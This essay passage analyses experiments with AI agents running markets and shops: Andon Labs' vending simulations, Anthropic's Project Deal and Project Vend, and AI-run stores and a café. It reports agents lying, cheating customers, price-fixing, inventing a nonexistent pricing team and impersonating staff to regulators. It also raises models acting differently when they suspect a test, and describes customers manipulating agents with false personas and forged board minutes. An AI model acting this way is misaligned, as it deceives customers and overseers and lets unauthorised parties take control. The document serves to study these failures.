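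Rare conduct is also more likely to appear in a long run. According to a slide from Andon Labs' talk at AI Engineer (2026), Vending-Bench 2 runs for about 2,000 turns, while the other benchmarks on the slide run for 10 to 175. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of lying on each turn, independent of its earlier conduct, it would have a 1 percent chance of lying at least once in a 10-turn test and an 86 percent chance over 2,000 turns. A one-move fairness game could hardly detect such a tendency, even if it gave the model a chance to lie.

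### Would a generous profile have forecast any of this?

Most models that researchers have tested give about half in the dictator game. If giving half means that a model treats other people well, it should also pay refunds and treat customers honestly, but many of the market results contradict this. GPT-5.1 without an objective cheated nearly every customer with a big problem, and Opus 5 refunded less than $10 in six runs. Nobody seems to have published dictator results for these models alongside the market results, so it is possible, if unlikely, that they are exceptions.

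A stricter reading of the profile gives no forecast. Alpha and beta don't distinguish a discount obtained by lying from one obtained by placing a large order. An agent with a high beta might hesitate to take money from a supplier who earns less than it does, but a vending agent doesn't know what its suppliers earn. Giving refunds, telling the truth and keeping agreements are separate dispositions that neither game measures.

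Models' honesty also varies from one kind of market to another. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied markets such as school admissions, where participants submit ranked wishes and a fixed procedure assigns the places. Models ranked their true preferences much more often than people did under comparable rules. Under one of those procedures, truthful ranking is the best strategy, so a participant loses nothing by being honest, whereas Opus 4.6 got 40 percent off by falsely claiming loyalty. Incentives don't fully explain the difference, because models weren't always more truthful under procedures that reward truth than under one that doesn't guarantee that reward.

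Claude's conduct became milder between February and May and harsher again in June. To predict how the models rank, dictator gifts would have had to change in the same way.

The games are more likely to predict how models respond to instructions. Telling GPT-5.1 to care about fairness cut undertreatment from nearly 100 percent to 2 percent, and personas had similarly large effects in the transfer experiments. Someone who had seen a fairness instruction raise a model's dictator gifts could reasonably have guessed that it would also reduce fraud, but would probably have guessed wrong about profits, because the fair sellers' customers took all the gains from trade.

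### If the model thinks it is playing a game

Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in Andon Labs' July round knew they were in a simulation. If they took the Arena for a game in which lying is a legitimate move, their conduct there may predict little about how they would behave in a shop with real customers, such as Anthropic's Project Vend. Andon Labs' co-founder nevertheless concludes that even advanced models can't run real businesses without human supervision.

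In Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the philosopher Henry Shevlin says that current models understand well what they are and when someone is testing them. He expects less scheming from the models the public uses, because developers train them further to reinforce good behaviour. This is plausible, but the article offers no measurements to support it.

The size of the problem depends on how well a model can tell simulations from real shops. Suppose a model is ruthless 60 percent of the time when it believes it is in a simulation and 10 percent of the time when it believes the customers are real. If it recognises 90 percent of simulations, testers will see ruthless conduct in 55 percent of runs. If it also mistakes 20 percent of real shops for simulations, it will be ruthless toward real customers in 20 percent of cases. The simulation therefore overstates the real rate nearly threefold,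 but the real rate is still double the 10 percent a tester would expect from a model that always knew where it was. The extra cases happen because the model thinks nobody is getting hurt.

The bias can also run the other way. A model that treats the simulation as a possible test of its honesty may behave better there than it would in a real shop. Opus 4.8's clean record could reflect better values or a better ability to recognize tests, and it is hard to tell which from the logs of a simulated year.

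Dictator and ultimatum games have the same weakness as the vending machine simulation, since their $100 is as imaginary as the machine's balance. If a model treats the games as a test of fairness and the simulation as a contest to win, its generosity in the games predicts its behavior in a real sale no better than its ruthlessness in the simulation does.

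## Project Deal: agents trading real belongings for their owners

In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a week-long experiment in which language-model agents bought and sold its employees' belongings. Sixty-nine people from the San Francisco office took part, and afterwards they handed over the snowboards, paintings and ping-pong balls that their agents had sold. Because the goods and money were real, the experiment is a better guide than a simulated market to how an agent would sell someone's belongings. Anthropic published the results in April 2026.

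### Four markets, one of them real

Claude, Anthropic's model, first interviewed each participant for under ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt for that person's agent and gave each agent $100 to spend.

The agents traded on Anthropic's Slack. They took turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Owners couldn't step in, and agents couldn't consult them. At the end, Anthropic gave each person a gift card for $100, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

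Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people, goods and instructions. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In Runs B and C, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only the deals in Run A counted, but participants didn't learn this until they had answered a survey about all four.

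The agents in Run A made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The blogger dgallitelli, whose analysis draws on the project's technical appendix, reports 575 items per market, so about a third of the items in Run A sold. Across all four markets, agents made 782 deals, with a median price of $12 and a mean of $20.05.

The two all-Opus markets had the same model, owners and goods but produced quite different numbers of deals. The blog's counts imply that the mixed markets produced 364 deals, which leaves 418 for the all-Opus markets. Run D must therefore have had 232, about a quarter more than Run A's 186. The only planned difference was that participants could watch Run A on Slack, though they couldn't intervene. Chance may explain much of the gap, because each early deal changes how much money the buyer has left and what the other agents can still buy. A forecast of Run D based on Run A's count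 would have been off by 46 deals.

### What the stronger model was worth

People represented by Opus made 2.07 more deals per market than people represented by Haiku (p = 0.001; if the models were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise about once in a thousand experiments). The estimate compares each person's results across Runs B and C, so it doesn't depend on who owned the most attractive things. The average participant made about five deals in each mixed market, so two more is a lot. An item was also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus was offering it, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

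To estimate the effect on prices, Anthropic relied on the 161 items that sold in at least two markets. Its regression amounts to

price = usual price of the item + adjustment for the market + 2.68 (if Opus sells) − 2.45 (if Opus buys).

The two effects nearly cancel when both owners have the same model, so two Opus agents should settle within 23 cents of the price two Haiku agents would reach. The same item should sell for $5.13 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus.

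Both effects are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.030 for sellers and 0.015 for buyers, but the estimates are imprecise. The p-values imply 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for the seller's gain and $0.50 to $4.40 for the buyer's saving. For an item at the median price of $12, the advantage could be anywhere from a few percent to about 40 percent of the price.

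Anthropic also looked at 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku. Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). A few expensive items can strongly affect this average. One lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku, and if it was among the 44, it accounts for about 68 cents of the $3.64. Opus asked for $60 for the ruby and several interested agents bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and then lowered its price.

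The agents chose which deals to make, and Anthropic warns that this may exaggerate the effect of the model. If Opus was better at finding buyers who badly wanted an item, some of the $2.68 comes from finding those buyers rather than bargaining with them. The owner profits either way, but forecasting how an agent bargains requires separating the two.

The average prices for each pairing in dgallitelli's analysis don't quite match the regression:

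| Seller | Buyer | Deals | Average price | Difference from Haiku selling to Haiku | Difference the regression implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | 52 | $19.69 | – | – |
| Opus | Haiku | 93 | $24.18 | +$4.49 | +$2.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | 104 | $18.84 | −$0.85 | −$2.45 |
| Opus | Opus | 115 | $18.63 | −$1.06 | +$0.23 |

Only Opus selling to Haiku stands out. Against Opus buyers, Opus sellers got slightly less on average than Haiku sellers did. If this pattern is real, the stronger model has an advantage as a seller only when the buyer's model is weaker, and a single score for each model could not predict that. But the rows contain different goods, and a few more snowboards in the second row might produce the difference. The regression avoids this problem by comparing each item with itself, but it assumes that the seller's model has the same effect whichever model is buying.

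Haiku's owners got fewer deals and worse prices, which weaker bargaining explains better than generosity does. An agent that gives up part of its own gain should find it easier to close deals, and so should one that accepts offers readily. An agent that resists getting less than the other side should refuse more deals but get better prices in those it accepts. Weaker bargaining was also the better explanation when Zhu and colleagues matched unequal models in simulated sales. Haiku may also have been worse at searching hundreds of listings for things its owner wanted.

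### One bike, two prices

In the best-documented sale, the buying agent's owner had asked for it to talk like an exasperated cowboy. The agent announced that it wanted a bike and had up to $100 to spend. Another agent asked about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs. The buyer mentioned the tyres and the latch and suggested they "meet in the middle" at $55. The seller offered to "split the difference" at $65, and the buyer accepted.

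Only the second of these offers splits the difference, since $65 is halfway between $75 and $55. For $55 to be the midpoint in the first, the buyer would have had to start at $35, a figure neither agent had mentioned. The buyer's agent phrased an ordinary low bid as a compromise, and the seller's agent then gave up half of the remaining gap. Anyone counting compromise offers in the transcript by their wording would find two instead of one.

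Opus sold the bike in that conversation. In another of the four markets, Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The two owners were the same in both markets, so their reservation prices should have been the same too. Only one price splits a given surplus equally, so at least one of the two sales was unequal. Which one depends on reservation prices that Anthropic's report doesn't give. Here are three possibilities:

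| Seller's lowest price | Buyer's highest price | Equal-split price | Seller's share of surplus at $65 | Seller's share at $38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $100 | $65 | 50% | 11% |
| $20 | $83 | $51.50 | 71% | 29% |
| $10 | $66 | $38 | 98% | 50% |

In the first row, Opus got an equal split and Haiku gave most of the gain away. In the last row, Haiku got an equal split and Opus took almost everything. A forecast of an even split would be right about one model and badly wrong about the other in both rows, but which model it got right would depend on the row. The $100 budget that the buyer's agent announced doesn't show which row is correct, because it was for any bike, and a broken one may be worth less to the buyer.

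Anthropic's report gives prices but not shares. The interviews covered sellers' lowest prices and what people would pay for the things they wanted, and those answers might let someone work out the shares for at least some of the 782 deals. That would make Project Deal much more useful for testing fairness forecasts.

Comparing a price with an owner's budget doesn't always show whether the owner benefited from the trade. One agent bought its owner the exact model of snowboard he already had. A second board is probably worth much less to him than the first, so he may have lost out even if other people would call the price fair.

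### Telling an agent to bargain hard

One participant told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to come across to colleagues as nice, not as a haggler. Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and decide which owners had asked for aggressive bargaining. According to dgallitelli, about 41 percent had.

Items sold under aggressive instructions went for about $6 more, but their owners had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the effect shrank to around $1 and wasn't statistically significant. The table compares the effects of aggressive instructions with the effects of having Opus. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published p-values.

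| Outcome | Having Opus instead of Haiku | Giving aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (−0.2 to 13.5) | +5.2 points (−7.7 to 18.1) |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 ($0.30 to $5.10) | +$0.95 (−$0.80 to $2.70), after accounting for asking prices |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 (−$4.40 to −$0.50) | +$0.56 (−$3.30 to $4.50) |

(The $0.95 is hard to interpret. Anthropic states it in dollars, but describes the outcome in that regression as a fraction, namely how much of the gap between the asking price and the lowest acceptable price the agent captured.)

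Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, and dgallitelli calls prompting a placebo. The intervals don't strongly support either claim. Aggressive instructions might have saved buyers as much as $3.30 per item, which is more than the estimated saving from having Opus. The model and the instructions also had similar estimated effects on the chance of a sale. The effect of the model is easier to measure because Anthropic assigned models at random and could compare the same person with both. Owners chose their own instructions, so that comparison is between different people with different belongings.

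Controlling for asking prices may also remove part of the effect of an owner's aggressiveness. The adjustment is right if aggressive owners asked for more only because their belongings were more valuable. But asking a high price is also a way to bargain hard, and in the simulated sales the opening price strongly influenced the final one. An owner may gain more by giving the agent a high asking price than by telling it to be tough.

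The agents could follow instructions about style. The agent playing a cowboy stayed in character even while selling a stuffed toy dog. The personas that greatly changed models' choices in the transfer experiments, however, told the models what to value. "Negotiate hard" tells an agent how to pursue a goal it already has, and Claude may have been trying to get a good price for every owner anyway.

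Anthropic acknowledges that its result is "somewhat in tension" with Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that outcomes varied a great deal with who had written an agent's instructions. Both findings could be right, because Imas and colleagues' comparison included every difference between writers, such as skill at directing an agent, while Anthropic tested a single trait. Claude also interviewed Project Deal's participants instead of having them write prompts from scratch, and a standard interview may have evened out differences in how well people give instructions.

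### Why an average of 4 doesn't mean the deals were fair

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic writes that participants couldn't perceive the inequality between the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* states in its headline that the losers "don't even notice".

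An average near 4 is weak evidence that the deals were fair, because ratings of deals that are unfair in opposite directions cancel out. If half the deals were rated 1 and half were rated 7, the average would be 4 even though participants thought every deal was very unfair. Anthropic's report doesn't include the spread of the ratings, and neither does dgallitelli's analysis, which gives slightly different averages of 4.053 and 4.045.

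What the average fairness ratings show also depends on which party each end of the scale refers to. Anthropic describes the ends only as unfair to one party and unfair to the other. Suppose an owner notices that Haiku paid $5 too much for a lamp and sold a chair for $5 too little. If 1 means unfair to the buyer and 7 means unfair to the seller, the owner might rate the lamp deal 3 and the chair deal 5. The average would be 4, the midpoint, even though the owner noticed both losses. If 1 means unfair to the person giving the rating, the owner would rate both deals 3, and the average would reflect the losses.

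Two simple calculations would avoid most of this ambiguity. One is to average the ratings' distance from 4, so that opposite ratings don't cancel out. The other is to average each model's ratings separately for purchases and sales.

The rest of the survey doesn't have this problem, but it is small. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had acted for them. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and eleven preferred Haiku's. That difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.345), but significance would have required a split of at least 20 to 8. If 61 percent of all owners prefer Opus's results, as in this sample, a survey of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in six.

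Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.22 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but this difference was also not significant (p = 0.378). The data are compatible with both no difference and an advantage of about 0.7 points. They show that people didn't notice a large difference, though they may have noticed a small one.

A disadvantage of this size would be easy to miss. An owner who makes five deals and does $2.50 worse on each loses about $13, plus whatever the missed deals would have been worth. Participants saw their results from all four markets, so some could compare several prices for the same item, but someone who sends an agent to sell a bike normally sees only one price. Anthropic's worry that people with weaker agents won't realise they are losing money therefore seems reasonable, although its fairness ratings don't establish it.

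A low price can still be fair. If a bike is worth $30 to the seller and $100 to the buyer, a seller who accepts $60 instead of $65 loses $5 but still gets 43 percent of the surplus. The owner could reasonably call that deal fair and still want a better agent. Participants usually didn't know what the item was worth to the other side, so they may have judged fairness by the usual second-hand price rather than by whether the gains were split equally.

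### Colleagues trading through Claude

Anthropic's published account doesn't mention the agents playing any fairness games, so there are no game results to compare with the prices. Running the games on Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 afterwards would be a weak test of whether the results predict how models rank in trading, because even a worthless test would put two models in the right order half the time.

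Both sides of every deal also ran on Claude. If Claude tends to answer a counteroffer by splitting the difference, two Claude agents will often settle halfway between their latest offers and appear to share a sense of fairness. The same habit could be expensive against a model that opens with an extreme price. In the simulated sales, DeepSeek-V3's splits were nearly equal when it traded with itself but not when it sold to o3.

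The owners were volunteers who worked for the same company and met in person to exchange their goods. Some cared more about being pleasant than about a few dollars, and told their agents so. One agent offered a free day with its owner's dog because the owner wanted someone to enjoy it. Another bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3 as a present for itself, because its owner had allowed it one purchase under $5. A researcher who saw only the prices might think that the first agent was generous and that the second wrongly spent its owner's money on itself, but both were doing what their owners wanted.

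Some agents also seem to have acted like people on a classifieds site. During the long exchange about the dog, one said it had replied slowly because it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating how people talk online. Offers to split the difference could come from the same imitation, since people selling second-hand goods often make such offers. That would fit the norm account, in which a model's behavior depends on what the situation resembles, and would give little reason to expect the same behavior when an agent buys steel for a manufacturer.

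Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. It expects agents that trade with companies to face different incentives, and it warns that counterparts may trick an agent into revealing information or hide instructions in a message. The published results don't show how well Opus or Haiku would resist these tactics. In the published transcripts, the strongest plea of poverty came from the cowboy, who advertised that he had $100 and later called himself a humble cowpoke without much money. The seller's agent took only $10 off its asking price.

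## Project Vend and other shops run by agents with real customers

The agents in Project Deal traded with other copies of Claude. In Project Vend, which Anthropic started earlier in 2025 with Andon Labs, an agent ran a small office shop for human customers, who could ask for a lower price as often as they liked and often got one. The agent handed out discount codes, sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and gave away some of its stock.

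Most models, including Claude 3 Haiku, give about half in the dictator game, and the same generosity could explain why a model running a shop gives away tungsten. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs reports fairness-game results for the models that ran these shops, so nobody can check the connection directly. One can still go through the episodes and ask whether generosity explains them better than other causes do.

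### A month of trading in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) covers the first phase. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make profits by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

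The prompt made Claudius the owner, so the stock it gave away was nominally its own. The shop therefore resembles a dictator game more than most of the delegation experiments do, since in those the agent handled a principal's money.

Claudius could search the web, email wholesalers, talk to customers on Slack and change prices at the checkout. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and charged by the hour for restocking. Claudius also kept notes, because the shop's full history wouldn't fit into its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

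The customers were Anthropic employees, who tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions.

The shop lost money. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

### Discounts, cubes and a six-pack of Irn-Bru

Customers talked Claudius into many discount codes, and it let other people use those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, and when one of them pointed out that employees made up 99 percent of its customers, Claudius replied that this was an excellent point. After further discussion, it announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

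The number of discounts an agent grants is a poor measure of how much it gives away. If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, a 25 percent discount cuts the profit from $1 to $0.25, so the shop has to sell four times as many drinks to earn the same. But if the shop first raises the price to $4, the same discount only brings it back to $3, and the customer saves nothing.

The reversal is more informative than the discounts. Claudius agreed with the customers who wanted discounts and also with the employee who criticised them. It had reason to defend the discounts if it had a settled wish to be generous, and reason not to bring them back if the criticism had convinced it. A tendency to agree with the latest message would explain both steps, as would forgetting, if the plan to end the discounts had dropped out of the context window.

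An employee asked for a cube as a joke, and others then wanted cubes too. Claudius quoted them prices without checking what the cubes cost, so it more likely sold at a loss by mistake than on purpose. If the sales below cost were deliberate, plain altruism could explain them, but inequity aversion couldn't. In the short tests described earlier, three models weighted their own and the other player's payoffs about equally. Like the bicycle seller with those weights, such an agent has no reason to prefer one price to another, so it could deliberately sell at a loss.

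The altruistic agent would also have sold the Irn-Bru. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of this Scottish soft drink, which costs $15 online, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions. If the drink was worth exactly $100 to the customer, the sale would have created a gain of $85. The agent with equal weights would value that at 42.5. The fair-minded bicycle seller, with a beta of 0.6, would get 85 − 0.6 × 85 = 34 from selling at $100, and would still benefit with any beta below 1. That seller might have asked for only $57.50 to split the gain equally, but it wouldn't have ignored the offer, because ignoring it left both sides with no gain.

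Claudius didn't comply with this request either, so the cause was poor commercial judgement rather than a tendency to say yes. Poor judgement also explains why Claudius kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that employees could get it free from the fridge next to it. Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased Sumo Citrus from $2.50 to $2.95.

Anthropic thinks weak scaffolding very likely caused many of the mistakes. It also speculates that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree immediately to requests for things like discounts. The Irn-Bru and Coke Zero cases don't fit the second explanation.

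### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, found that the shop was doing much better and that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Claudius now ran two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. It had moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic had also changed a great deal besides the model.

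| Change | How it could have raised profits |
|---|---|
| Newer models | Better arithmetic and judgement, or more resistance to pressure |
| Inventory system that always shows what each item cost | Fewer accidental sales below cost |
| Required research before quoting a price or delivery time | Higher and more realistic prices |
| Links for collecting payment before ordering | Less unpaid stock |
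| Stricter prompts | Fewer unwise discounts |
| A supervising agent with sales targets | More pressure to make money |
| A separate agent for T-shirts and other merchandise | New products, many of them profitable |
| Customers growing tired of asking for deals | Fewer discounts to refuse |

Only the first row is about the model, and the last row isn't about the agent. Anthropic introduced the changes gradually and says there was no clear boundary between the phases, so no one can say how much each change contributed.

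Anthropic counts among the changes that helped most a new instruction in Claudius's prompt to check the price and delivery time before giving a quote. In the first phase, Claudius had tended to answer requests immediately with a low price. With the new instruction, its quotes went up. A rule like this prevents losses whether the model is generous, compliant or careless, so the higher prices are not evidence that the model had become less generous.

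The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, is harder to assess. Anthropic introduced it partly to stop the discounts, and afterwards discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. Cash also turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89 percent of the total. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks the two had many of the same blind spots. Cash's bookkeeping was also unreliable. In one message it subtracted revenue of $2,649.20 from a target of $15,000 and got $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

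The 80 percent also needs a denominator. The number of discounts an agent gives is

number of requests × share of requests granted.

If customers had made 100 requests for discounts before and the agent had granted 90 percent of them, it would have given 90 discounts. If they then made only 40 requests and the agent granted 45 percent, it would have given 18, a fall of 80 percent. The share of requests the agent granted would have only halved, and the rest of the fall would have come from customers asking less often. Anthropic mentions that its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals but doesn't say how many requests they made.

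The shop may also have replaced some of its discounts with other giveaways, since refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 25 percent discount on a $4 item costs the shop $1, while a full refund costs it $4. If the shop used to give 100 such discounts and 10 refunds, cutting the discounts to 20 would save $80, and raising the refunds to 30 would cost the same amount. Anthropic says the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash.

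Some of Claudius's remaining mistakes were not generous. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to recruit the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius and Cash were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until someone told them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

### What the newer model didn't fix

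Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives some separate evidence on the newer models. By then the company had seven machines in the offices of AI firms and similar companies. The machines had run on six different language models and sold more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 people. None of the machines had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs' staff stepped in regularly.

One agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, started a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. It offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer said he would buy a thousand of those credits for $1,000, and the agent replied that he could have $1,000 of credit for that price, which would not have harmed the shop. When the customer asked it to do the sum correctly, the agent apologised and offered him $50,000 of credit, then let him use some of it to pay for the credit itself. It also agreed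 to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When someone asked whether it could afford all this, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 for $40 in revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders.

Claudius used Claude 4 Sonnet early in the second phase, so the move from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 can't have been enough to stop the giveaways. The procedures and visible costs probably helped. Sonnet 4.5 may have helped more than Sonnet 4 did, but these cases don't involve it.

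The Happy Hour distinguishes generosity from compliance better than the discount codes do. In a single exchange, the price of a dollar's credit fell from $1 to two cents because the customer insisted. If the agent had wanted to be that generous, it could have offered two cents in its first reply. But the agent also made arithmetic mistakes, so the episode doesn't distinguish compliance from poor bookkeeping.

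Andon Labs found that its agents gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly forbade them. Reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether a plan was feasible worked well to counter this. That result fits an agent that is easily swayed by the latest message, since a reminder is also a message, or one that has lost sight of its goal. It fits less well with a strong, stable preference for giving things away, which a reminder shouldn't remove.

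Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told an agent running on gpt-oss-20b that he feared its prices favoured other customers, and asked who made sure they were fair to everyone. The agent described a four-person pricing team that did not exist and, when he asked, supplied their names. Its hidden reasoning included the thought that it should mention valuing fairness. An agent can evidently say it values fairness without having any procedure for ensuring it, and a short game might measure only what the agent says.

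Customers tried to trick the agents several times a day at every site. Some copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5. A person had to approve each purchase, so no order went through. Anyone comparing fairness-game results with such records would have to decide whether to count the price an agent agrees to or the price a customer pays.

### The Wall Street Journal's machine

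In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a vending machine in a newsroom that neither company controlled. Joanna Stern's account for the Wall Street Journal, which To Vima republished, covers three weeks and two versions of Claudius. The first ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the second ran on Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash as its supervisor.

At first only a few journalists could talk to Claudius, and it kept strictly to its rules. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 people. One of them spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all meant to last a day. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, so it set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red,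 though the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

The second version, introduced after a week, ended the free promotion and turned down requests for lower prices and special orders. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story came back with a forged document about the company's legal status and forged board minutes suspending Cash's powers and all profit-making. Cash questioned the documents but eventually accepted them, and everything was free again.

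This is the closest these trials come to comparing two agents with the same customers. But it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, because Sonnet 4.5 and Cash were introduced together. The customers had also had a week of practice by then.

Even so, the order of events fits poorly with the idea that the agent was a generous shopkeeper, because a generous shopkeeper doesn't usually need 140 messages before starting to give things away. The forged minutes also worked by changing what Claudius and Cash believed about who was in charge. Their mistake was to believe the documents, since a loyal agent would have obeyed a real board's order to stop charging even if it had no interest in the customers' welfare.

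Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested another cause, that the context window had filled up and the model had lost track of its goals and rules. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, added that the model had fewer guardrails than the one the public uses. Either factor could make the shop's results a poor guide to how an ordinary copy of Claude would behave in a new conversation.

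### A shop and a café with staff

Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that Andon Labs moved on to whole shops and cafés within about a year of installing a machine at Anthropic. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a boutique in an expensive part of San Francisco. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, Andon Labs paid for a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a debit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first, hired people because it couldn't do physical work such as stocking shelves.

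Luna was not a generous seller, and the reporter found its prices steep even for San Francisco. The shop had no price tags, so that customers would have to pick up a phone and ask. Luna quoted one customer $28 for a mug with its smiley-face logo. It also quoted $14 for a handful of pistachios and $10 for a bar of soap.

Luna was very lenient with its staff. Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a Chinese account of Andon Labs' findings, reports that Luna and Mona, the agent in charge of a café in Stockholm, approved all 26 requests for time off. Employees at Luna's San Francisco shop were late 27 times and never got a formal warning. When one asked to work every day in May to save for a car, Luna agreed, although local law forbids working seven days in a row, and the researchers had to step in. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* adds that an employee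 who had forgotten her credit card asked for a small advance on her wages. Luna offered to send the money by Venmo but had no Venmo account.

An agent that says yes to people who ask would behave this way. Employees asked for things and got them, whereas the customers in the newspaper's account asked only for the price. It would be hard to predict both the $28 mug and the days off from a single measure of generosity.

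Two episodes do look like real generosity. An employee asked for a day off at short notice for a friend's graduation. Luna found that nobody could cover the shift, so the employee decided not to go. Luna insisted that the employee go, and the shop stayed closed for a day. In Stockholm, Mona offered a job candidate more pay than the candidate had asked for. Nobody was pressing either agent at that point. Kindness seems at least as likely as the other possible explanations, which are that Luna was still granting the original request and that Mona misjudged the going rate.

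The best-known episode at Andon Market is the dismissal of an employee. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that he was late for 17 of 23 shifts while Luna lost track of the attendance policy it had written. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that Luna recommended a formal warning after Andon Labs' staff told it to look for the policy. A staff member then told Luna that several formal talks had already taken place, and asked it to think about whether this was really the right job for the employee. Luna recommended letting him go. In Profile's Russian report *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, Petersson concedes that the staff member's question was leading.

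So the agent was lenient while employees were writing to it and became strict when its supervisors hinted that it should. The new information about earlier talks was also a good reason to become stricter, so this is weaker evidence of compliance than it first appears.

Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8 when it made that recommendation. In July, when it ran on Claude Fable 5, an employee wrote that they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue". A month earlier, in Andon Labs' simulated market, the same model had started price-fixing among its rivals. Fable 5 was lenient with the employee and ruthless with its rivals, and one average gift in a dictator game can't represent both.

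### Losing money without giving it away

A shop's losses are a poor measure of how generous its agent is. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that Andon Market's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months. (Entrepreneur puts the loss at $62,000, which may confuse the money lost with the money left.) Andon Labs attributes the fall partly to lenient management. But five months' rent is $37,500. If the rent was paid from that balance, it explains all but $1,314 of the fall, and a strict manager would have had to pay it too. By September the shop also seems to have lacked customers. According to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a visiting reporter found none.

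The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 with an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales by early May and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. No supplier had pleaded with Mona to buy them. When the staff explained the problem, Mona suggested using an oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

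Mona also signed a three-year fixed-price contract for electricity instead of finding the cheapest supplier. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) connects this with BankID, a Swedish digital identity that many firms asked for and an AI agent can't have. Mona probably overpaid because it had fewer suppliers to choose from than a person would, though the price alone could look like generosity to the power company.

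An agent can be lenient with its staff and still deceive others. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

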